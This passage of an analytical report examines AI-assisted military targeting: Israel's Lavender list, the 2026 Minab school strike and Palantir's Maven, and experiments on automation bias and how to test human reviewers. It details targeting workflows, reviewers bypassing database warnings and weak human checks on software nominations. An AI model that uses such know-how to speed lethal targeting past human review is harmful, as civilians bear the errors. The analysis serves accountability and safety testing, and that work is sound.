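5. **What the analyst adds.** The analyst can judge whether a result looks plausible or check something the software has not used, such as sex in the reported case. Training, fatigue and working hours affect how many errors this catches.
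6. **How to find the person again.** Locating a marked man needs its own error rate and checks. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform classifies and locates him at once, but software that rates people from data separates the two steps.

Wolf first asks for a measured error rate, because without it a commander can't tell whether the method distinguishes adequately between fighters and civilians. If the rate is very high and analysts do not correct the errors, the attacks could be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. At lower error rates, he considers a further precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or missed militants.

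This test depends on how a military counts the benefit. Wolf writes that halving the error rate does much more good if it starts at 20 percent than at 1 percent. That is true per target, but halving a 1 percent rate on a list of 37,000 people would still prevent 185 of them from being wrongly marked. The military should therefore count the number of people spared as well as the change in the error rate.

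Spending 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly ten days for a hundred analysts working twelve-hour days. That is a lot of work, but not obviously impossible in a campaign that lasted months, and the army could have begun with the people it intended to attack first. It is unknown whether the army had a hundred analysts to spare.

Wolf asks commanders to balance error rates but says little about how to establish who belongs to an armed group when members hide it. He also treats Lavender's rating as a probability, but a rating of 90 means a 90 percent chance of being a militant only if someone has checked that about nine in ten people with that rating are militants.

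### The case for the software

People also misidentify targets, and Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to wrongly mark more civilians than they do. A program that compares many sources could detect a contradiction that a tired analyst would miss. B. had a low opinion of his own review, but said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

In an opinion piece for Israel National News, summarised in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, Amy Neustein argues that Israel had little time because Hamas held more than 240 hostages and foreign governments were pressing for a shorter campaign. She thinks relying only on human review might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. If the alternative to using a list with a 10 percent error rate was bombing whole districts on weaker intelligence, the software could have saved civilians.

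The strength of this reply depends on how many strikes the army would have carried out without the software. If it would have attacked the same number of people on worse information, even an imperfect tool would help. But the officers said the army turned to automation because it wanted to attack junior militants whom it had not routinely tracked before the war. In that case, some of the strikes might not have happened without Lavender. More targets can also mean more mistakes, even at a lower error rate. For example, software that gets 10 percent of 10,000 targets wrong would produce 1,000 mistaken targets, compared with 20 from a manual process that gets 20 percent of 100 wrong.

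The case for the software is stronger when analysts use it to check targets they already have. It could then flag a phone that has changed hands or a man whose records show a civilian job, without adding anyone to the list. The IDF described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which is close to this use, while the officers described software that generated the targets. Neither the IDF nor its critics have published an error rate for the earlier manual process, so the claim that Lavender improved verification remains untested.

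## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. The worked log entry about a rocket store that had become a clinic involves the same hazard, an outdated target record.

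People created that record, and it was wrong years before any AI system processed it. The dispute over Minab is partly about whether people relied on software to check human work, whereas the dispute over Lavender was about how carefully people checked the software's output.

### The unpublished inquiry

About nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, according to an article in The Atlantic that Lebanon24 summarised. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, which carried out the strike, ordered the investigation in March, and a general from outside the command led it. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen wrote that, according to lawmakers, the general had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since. In October, The Straits Times reported in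 *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to delay the report until after the elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still going on.

Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on officials directly involved in the inquiry. These officials are well placed to know, but they said they could share only part of what they had found. Nobody outside the Pentagon can check their account against the documents.

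There is better public evidence that the missiles were American. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Reuters reported on 5 March that a first internal review had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

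The Pentagon also skipped a standard review. Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages, and in the third they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said the military finished the first two stages within a week but had not ordered the third by early July. An American official told CNN that the formal investigation replaced it, but one of the sources said the two could have run together. The sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Keeping the interviews confidential may protect an inquiry into fault, but it also delays any correction to the process that produced the error.

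### How many people died

| Count | Dead | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a research group that tracks civilian casualties | 157 to 168, of whom it has identified 123 children and 34 adults | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, as a total | 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, with a breakdown | 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 | Cohen |
| Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |
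| Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor | At least 175 | Crootof |

The Airwars count is the most useful because the group spent months verifying names, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. All the children Airwars identified were 13 or younger. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars also estimated that 95 to 111 people were injured.

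The figure of 168 seems to have changed meaning as it spread, since some reports use it for everyone who died and others for the children alone. A count of 14 adults cannot be right if Airwars has correctly identified 34. The death toll could still change, because neither foreign reporters nor researchers could visit the site, Iran shut down the internet on the day of the strike, and families feared punishment for speaking out.

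Parents were among the dead because the school was sending children home. Staff began telephoning families after news of bombs falling on Tehran arrived at about 9.40 a.m. At 10.15, state media announced the closure of schools across the country. One father collected his son and heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving.

### From a new wall to a missile

The table below shows the reported pathway. Only the school's presence in public sources and the changes to the site rest mainly on evidence that outsiders can inspect.

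| Step | What reportedly happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| The site changes use | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base, but the target record stays the same | Satellite images for the walls; unnamed officials for the record |
| An analyst notices | In 2019 an analyst logs the changes in a system with no link to the main database | Unnamed officials |
| Staff prepare for war | The site goes into Maven, Palantir's planning software, and becomes a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed officials in the inquiry |
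| Commanders approve targets | They bypass warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran is severely out of date | CNN's unnamed sources |
| Last chances to check | Nobody from a civilian-protection team reviews the site | Unnamed officials in the inquiry |
| The strike | Two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds | Unnamed officials; the Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit |

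Accounts of when the site changed differ by a year or two. The Associated Press puts the conversion more than a decade ago. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, dates the barrier and separate entrance to 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest builders had finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

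Accounts also differ on what the analyst found in 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst detected changes and logged remarks about them. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the finding was not shared widely enough among military and intelligence staffs. The remedy depends on which account is correct. Identifying a school should lead directly to an entry on the no-strike list, while a note about a physical change, such as a new wall, is useful only if someone is responsible for finding out the reason for it.

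The people who developed targets did not know about the school. Their main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, warned of long-standing deficiencies. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting the record.

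Old imagery may not fully explain the strike. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the pictures were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall had stood for at least a year or two and the yard had a football pitch, so the pictures may already have shown the school. If so, newer pictures would have helped only if someone had studied them more closely or compared them with images from before the conversion. The public has not seen the pictures the staff used, so their quality and exact dates remain unknown.

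The pace of the campaign left less time for such comparisons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the administration's order for an overwhelming assault compressed the time for finalising the targets. But this was a planned strike on a fixed building, and the urgency came from the American plan. In the Gettysburg case, the crew thought a missile was about to hit the ship. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or a little over 11 hours for each of 30 analysts. That would be difficult in the last days before a war, but staff could have done much of it earlier.

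Target vetting was the obvious stage at which to check the site. American doctrine makes vetting optional, and the reports do not make clear whether anyone requested it for this site. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up specialist teams to reduce civilian harm, hiring about 166 people, according to Crootof (2026) in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Under Hegseth, it then cut several of these teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

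No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the remaining staff in planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so the command could skip them without breaking a rule.

One person could not have reviewed the whole first-day list in detail. At 30 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 50 ten-hour days. Ten people would need five days. The original team could therefore have covered the list only if it had some warning or focused on the buildings with the oldest records.

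It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. A specialist who checked only the main database would have found the same false entry. But the teams also mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, and this school was easy to find from public sources. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. The teams also developed less dangerous ways to carry out a strike, and an attack at night would have killed far fewer children even if nobody had corrected the record.

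The staffing cuts explain only some of the gaps. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. He said the new leadership's cuts stopped the centre's work on updating it.

### What Maven does and how accurate it is

The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data so that staff can plan strikes and follow operations in one program. Albergotti writes that it can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend the fuel and munitions for an attack. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. People involved in the Pentagon inquiry said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

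The false record of the Minab site already existed when staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, so Maven did not discover it. The program's output recommended the site as a target for the first day. The reports do not say how much that recommendation depended on Maven's ranking or the staff's own priorities. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is a much larger role than summarising documents. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently. These statements could all be true if "suggested" means ranking targets already on a list. None of the reports says that Claude proposed the school.

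The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are from February 2024, when Bloomberg reported on tests of its image recognition with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, with Maven falling below 30 percent in snow. No newer figures appear to be public. These were two years old by the time of the strike, and they measure how well Maven recognises objects in images, which is a different task from detecting that a target record wrongly lists a school as a naval building.

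The relevant figure for Minab would be the share of outdated records that Maven flagged. The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not say why the staff expected this. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said users often believe a tool does things that its contract does not promise.

If staff assume that an unflagged record has been checked, they may skip a check they would otherwise have made. In a hazard log, "Maven flags outdated records" would be a claimed safeguard, which the American safety standard requires programmes to verify. An engineer could have tested it by planting a few outdated records and seeing whether Maven flagged them. It's unclear whether anyone at Central Command tried this.

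Staff who save several hours preparing a target list could use them to check the intelligence behind it. In the Minab case, however, the officials described both faster preparation and a compressed deadline for more than 1,000 targets, so the campaign may have used up the time that Maven saved.

### The bypassed warnings

CNN's sources describe a different failure. According to Cohen, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school.

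This would be an override, because someone decided to proceed despite a machine's warning. A rule that compares today's date with the date of the last review could have produced the warning without machine learning, but CNN does not say how the warnings worked. It is unclear whether the school's own record carried a warning or whether a general warning covered many targets.

A warning that a record is old doesn't show that the building is now a school. Commanders who bypassed it would have been accepting an unknown risk, not knowingly attacking children. They could argue that such warnings are too common to be useful. If 900 of 1,000 targets carry one, a commander who removes them all has only 100 left to strike. Most old records of military bases probably still describe military bases, and the plan depended on paralysing Iran's forces before they could respond.

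The commander could check a flagged target without cancelling the strike. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 targets carry a warning and 1 percent of those are no longer military. Bypassing all the warnings would lead to three wrong strikes on average. If analysts spend 20 minutes checking each flagged target and catch 90 percent of the errors, the average falls to 0.3, and the checks take 100 hours of work. These figures are invented, but they show why the length of the delay matters. Commanders also need to know what a building is used for to judge whether destroying it will help the campaign.

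No record of the override is public, and the reports do not say whether one exists.

| Entry | What the commander should write down |
|---|---|
| Warning | Its exact wording, and the dates of the latest image and the latest review by an analyst |
| Scope | Whether the decision covers one target or a batch, with every target listed |
| Authority | Who made the decision and whether anyone objected |
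| Reason | What the campaign would lose by waiting, and how long a check would take |
| Missing checks | Which checks staff skipped and what they did instead |
| Possible error | What else the building could be, and who might be inside |
| Limits | When the permission expires, and any conditions, such as a fresh image or a strike at night |
| Result | What the building turned out to be, with a copy to whoever keeps the hazard log |

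"Expediency" would not be an adequate reason in such a record, because nobody could later judge whether the time saved was worth the risk. Listing each target would also make a blanket override harder. An official can approve a batch of 300 flagged targets in a few seconds, but would have to think longer before writing what else each building might be.

### The dispute over AI's part

| Account | Main claim | Basis |
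|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | People who gathered and reviewed the intelligence were to blame, and AI would probably not have made this error | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| Crootof, April | The Pentagon used a deeply flawed process and had scrapped its protections for civilians | Her analysis of public information |
| Los Angeles Times, September | Many failures combined, including overreliance on Maven | Officials involved in the inquiry |
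| Palantir, September | The company is not responsible for the data or for finding its flaws, and there is no evidence that its software was at fault | A company spokesperson |

The four accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Crootof blames institutions but also argues that AI can spread bad data faster and make people overconfident. The officials in the Los Angeles Times describe staff who relied too much on Maven, which is a problem with training and management as well as with the tool. Palantir could be right about its contract even if its customers misunderstood what they had bought.

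Accounts disagree more sharply over whether AI made the strike more likely. Albergotti's sources think it could have prevented the error, since software can compare images pixel by pixel and search far more material than people can. Software could plausibly have spotted the new wall and the painted playground. But the same sources say reviewers send a target for this kind of analysis only if they have already noticed something odd, and in this case they apparently had not. Albergotti's article, which concluded that early suspicion of AI was wrong, also appeared six months before the officials described staff who expected Maven to catch bad data.

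Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, supports parts of both positions. He told Semafor, which published Albergotti's article, that people could rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. He later said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and described targeting as a neglected career that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism.

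Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- **Maven's activity logs** would show what staff saw when they opened the site's record, how long they looked, and whether the program displayed its age. If Maven showed the warning clearly, it would be harder to blame the software.
- **Contracts, manuals and training material** would show whether anyone had told staff that Maven checked for outdated intelligence. A promise of that kind would weaken Palantir's denial, while a clear statement that users had to do the checking would support it.
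- **The approval file** would show who bypassed the warnings and whether anyone requested vetting. If commanders knew the record was old and went ahead anyway, a better alert might have made no difference.
- **The other targets from the first day** would show how many had equally old records and how many errors people or software caught. A comparison with lists prepared before Maven would be better still, because it could show whether faster preparation let more errors through.

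On the evidence so far, people and institutions bear most of the responsibility. The false record, the isolated note and the reported bypass do not depend on AI. Misplaced trust in Maven is a plausible further cause, but the only public evidence for it is what a few unnamed officials told one news organisation. Some staff may also have waited for Maven to warn them while their commanders dismissed warnings from elsewhere.

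A planner who saw the database warning but ignored it because Maven had flagged no problem would have shown automation bias. A planner who saw no warning and assumed Maven would have displayed one would have misunderstood the tool, which clearer training could correct. A commander who understood the warning and chose speed would not have been deferring to a machine.

### The UN finding and the questions from Congress

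In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. The Lamerd strike, on the same day as Minab, hit a sports complex and homes with tungsten pellets and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had not taken every practicable step to check what the Minab building was before attacking it, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

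The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. But the point about verification is strong, because an internet search is feasible before almost any planned strike.

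The bypassed warnings could matter in any later case, because a commander who knew the record was severely out of date took a risk with other people's lives, whereas one who had no reason to doubt it made a mistake. Crootof argues that criminal liability should require wilful action, but that this means nobody has to answer for wartime accidents or compensate the victims. She proposes compensation mechanisms that would not depend on proving a crime.

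Members of Congress have mostly asked for facts. In March, more than 120 Democrats asked Hegseth how extensively the military had used AI in the strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). About two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote again in July to ask for an unclassified account of what happened, what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent another such strike. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, also said Congress had not received enough information.

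In October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers pressed Hegseth again on civilian casualties. A draft defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to hand over the final Minab report within 30 days of finishing it. That deadline could have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still open. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release, and negotiators were still working on the final text.

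### Changes since the strike

Central Command has responded partly by using more AI to check targets. It made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

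Public information may be the most useful addition because it comes from outside the database that holds the false record, and a program that reread only that database might miss the error. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so an analyst could reject a false target and see it again on another list unless someone also corrects the database. The reports do not say whether Maven can now read the separate system where the 2019 analyst left the note.

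No published test shows that the changes work. A person familiar with Palantir's new features told the Los Angeles Times that they had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many anomalies the features missed or how many of their warnings were false. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to another deadly error.

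A proper test would plant outdated records among real ones and count how many Maven flags. If Maven flagged all 30 planted records in a trial, it could still miss nearly 10 percent in use, at 95 percent confidence. Testers would need 59 planted records, with no misses, to show that it misses fewer than 5 percent. They would also have to count false warnings, because busy staff may ignore a system that flags hundreds of sound records.

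The trial would also have to include the commanders. If Maven flags 90 percent of outdated records but commanders bypass half of its warnings, the process stops only 45 percent of the errors. CNN's account suggests that the problem in February was commanders bypassing warnings, and none of the reported changes limits who may bypass a warning or requires whoever does so to record why.

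## Experiments on when people follow or override the machine

In an experiment, researchers know which of the machine's recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many people accept them. Accident inquiries rarely have such a count. However, most experiments use students or members of the public, who know that nobody will die if they misjudge a target.

Researchers look for both automation bias and the opposite error, "algorithm aversion", in which people reject a machine's good advice in favour of their own judgement. The same person can make both errors within a few hours.

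### Nine countries and a simulated drone

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and those who knew more did so less. This pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Few participants knew much about AI, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered the study's quiz questions about it correctly.

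In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people random advice from a robot without telling them it was random. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

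| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their choice to fire or hold when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants were told in the robot's introduction that it could make mistakes, but most still deferred to it. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points on average, although its agreement carried no information. Agreement between an analyst and a program can therefore make an approval feel much safer than it is.

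These results don't fit the strict definition of automation bias well, because the participants had little evidence against the robot beyond a brief memory. Those who kept their own judgment had started out about 66 percent confident, and those who deferred to the robot about 49 percent. Deferring to an adviser when unsure is sensible if the adviser is better at the task, and participants in the online experiment believed the robot was. They received no feedback that could have corrected this belief. Targeting staff are often in a similar position, because they may never learn whether a target was valid.

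Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce a real targeting procedure, and they call for tests with military and police personnel. Their experiments are good evidence that people readily defer to advice they cannot check, but the 58 and 67 percent figures do not belong in a hazard log for trained analysts who can consult photographs.

### West Point cadets compared with the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

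Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with time limits of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice and could then revise it. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether participants heard that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. A control group received no advice. In the harder rounds one of the three features could be completely hidden, so the main analysis uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

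| Measure, easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all such rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted share switching where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that prediction | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all such rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

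The figures in the first row are low because they seem to count every round with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right. The predicted shares cover only rounds with wrong advice, so they are closer to what a safety engineer needs. In the statistical model, the cadets' odds of switching to wrong advice were about 60 percent lower than the public's, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 80 percent lower.

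Much of this difference could come from skill at the task. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common.

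Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' results, though they say the study cannot prove it. The AI part of this explanation has little support in their model, where people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. To test whether a course has an effect, researchers would have to assign some cadets to take it and others to wait.

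The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The count of 516 is about what one would expect if it covered every easier round in which a cadet received AI advice. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and then received the same answer from the AI would count as failing to follow correct advice, because the cadet had no reason to switch. The researchers warn that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The similar figures for the two groups are therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice as much as the public does.

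Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust, since people should rely more on better-tested tools. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more reliable than the other. In a real unit, trusting an adviser more because it was described as well tested would make a cadet safer only if the description were true.

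The study covers only errors in which people act on bad advice. It could not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking a civilian site because the software gave no warning, as some staff may have done before the Minab strike.

### Exercises with serving operators

The most prominent recent trials with serving personnel are the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, known as DASH. Software developers spend two weeks working alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat, to build tools for one part of the battle managers' job. The organisers then compare crews with and without the tools.

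DASH 2, in July 2025, involved choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 percent.

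Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the exercises, was more cautious, saying in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that some of the software's options were not viable. For example, it could match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for clouds that would block the weapon's sensor. He expected people to keep checking such plans for the foreseeable future.

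The volume makes those checks difficult. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and a person reviewing all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, people would look only at the few options the software ranked highest, so the error rate among those matters most. Neither Henley nor the general gives that rate.

DASH 3 brought in Canadian and British operators to plan more complicated operations. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent for people, who took about 19 minutes. This compares the best of several programs with typical human performance. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning made-up or irrelevant outputs, but Henley does not say how many outputs they checked. The simulation also did not fully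 include weather, so it was a weak test of mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon under cloud.

One operator in DASH 3 said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that using them had increased her trust. Greater trust is good for safety only if the operator still notices where the outputs fall short.

| Exercise | Main published result | Seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Faster, with many more options; accuracy similar to people's | None mentioned |
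| DASH 3, 2025 | Up to 90 percent faster; 97 percent of the best software's plans viable | None mentioned |
| Capstone, November 2025 | Faster battle management in a test with allies | Unclear |
| MASH, May 2026 | Early signs of faster decisions | Unclear |
| Latest DASH, reported September 2026 | A shared software framework worked; operators' mental effort fell, according to the organisers | None mentioned |

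Capstone included three other American services and the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025). MASH combined several tools and brought Space Force personnel into the crews. Its director told DefenseScoop that analysts were still working through the data. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that operators and developers in the latest sprint could see performance figures as soon as each trial ended. None of the published results include the number of bad recommendations that operators accepted.

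The Air Force may have more evidence than it has released. Its human-performance researchers collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, and the software made some invalid recommendations that nobody had planted as a test. If the logs record which of these the operators selected, analysts could still calculate how often they caught the invalid ones.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

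A programme might report that its reviewers override 6.8 percent of the software's recommendations, to show that they are not just approving everything. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 30 of the wrong nominations and 38 of the right ones. Reviewer B rejects 68 at random, which on average would include only three or four of the wrong ones. Both reviewers have an override rate of 6.8 percent.

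| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Wrong nominations caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 3.4 of 50 (6.8%) |
| Right nominations rejected | 38 of 950 (4%) | 64.6 of 950 (6.8%) |
| Wrong targets among 932 approvals | 20 (2.1%) | 46.6 (5%) |

B's approved list is shorter than the software's original list but has the same error rate. The same override rate could also come from a reviewer who rejects all 50 errors plus 18 valid targets under a strict secondary rule, or from one who rejects 68 valid targets and misses every error. An override rate alone is therefore very weak evidence about safety.

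A trial has to measure the catch rate and the false-rejection rate separately. The difference between them is a simple check on whether a reviewer adds information. It is 56 percentage points for reviewer A and zero for reviewer B. It would also be zero for anyone who rejects at random, no matter how often they reject.

The final decision matters more than whether the person switched answers. Under the cadet study's definition, a person who starts with the wrong answer and keeps it after the AI gives the same answer has not shown automation bias, because the person did not switch. In a targeting cell, that agreement could still lead to a strike on a civilian building.

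### Making the trial resemble the job

Pace can change both rates. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors with five minutes per target may catch far fewer with 20 seconds, the time one officer said he spent on each target from Lavender. A trial should run at the planned wartime pace for a full shift and separately record the time reviewers spend on correct and incorrect nominations. If they spend no longer on the incorrect ones, they may not be noticing anything odd about them.

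Researchers should measure workload separately from performance, because a crew can perform well for an hour through effort it could not sustain all night. They can ask operators to rate their effort, or give them a small extra task and see when they start to neglect it. The experiment should also include interruptions, missing data and messages from headquarters if the real job has them.

Rare errors are difficult to reproduce in experiments. In the cadet and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than any useful targeting tool should be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a tool is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so the remaining errors of a good tool can be harder to catch.

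If only 2 of 1,000 nominations were wrong and reviewer A kept the same habits, A would reject about 41 targets, 40 of them valid. Colleagues would soon complain about the delays, and A might start objecting less. A trial in which many nominations were wrong would not create that pressure.

In the experiments above, participants committed to an answer before they received advice. Targeting software usually presents its nomination first, and the analyst may never form a separate opinion. People might follow wrong advice more often when they see it first, so the trial should present information in the same order the unit will see it.

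In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had used a deliberately biased AI system kept making its errors after it was taken away. In a trial comparing work with and without software, a crew that had just used a faulty tool would therefore make a poor manual baseline. Using separate crews would solve the problem, but the trial would need more people.

### How many seeded errors are enough

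A reviewer who catches all 50 seeded errors in a trial may still miss some in service. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* independent errors is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95 percent confidence, which is 5.8 percent for 50 errors. Dividing three by the number of seeded errors gives a quick approximation.

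Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 seeded errors with no misses. One miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6 percent, and the trial would then need roughly 470 seeded errors to show a rate below 1 percent. Reviewer A caught 30 of 50 errors, so A's plausible catch rate is 45 to 74 percent, which is enough to reject a claim that A catches 90 percent.

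A trial in which seeded errors are rare must be very large. If 1 percent of nominations are wrong, reviewers must process 30,000 nominations to see 300 errors. Thirty reviewers could each process 1,000 in under six hours at 20 seconds per nomination, but would need 333 hours each at 20 minutes per nomination. For slow and careful reviews, the organisers could spread the seeded errors over months of routine training, or accept a higher error rate and acknowledge that reviewers may be more alert than in service.

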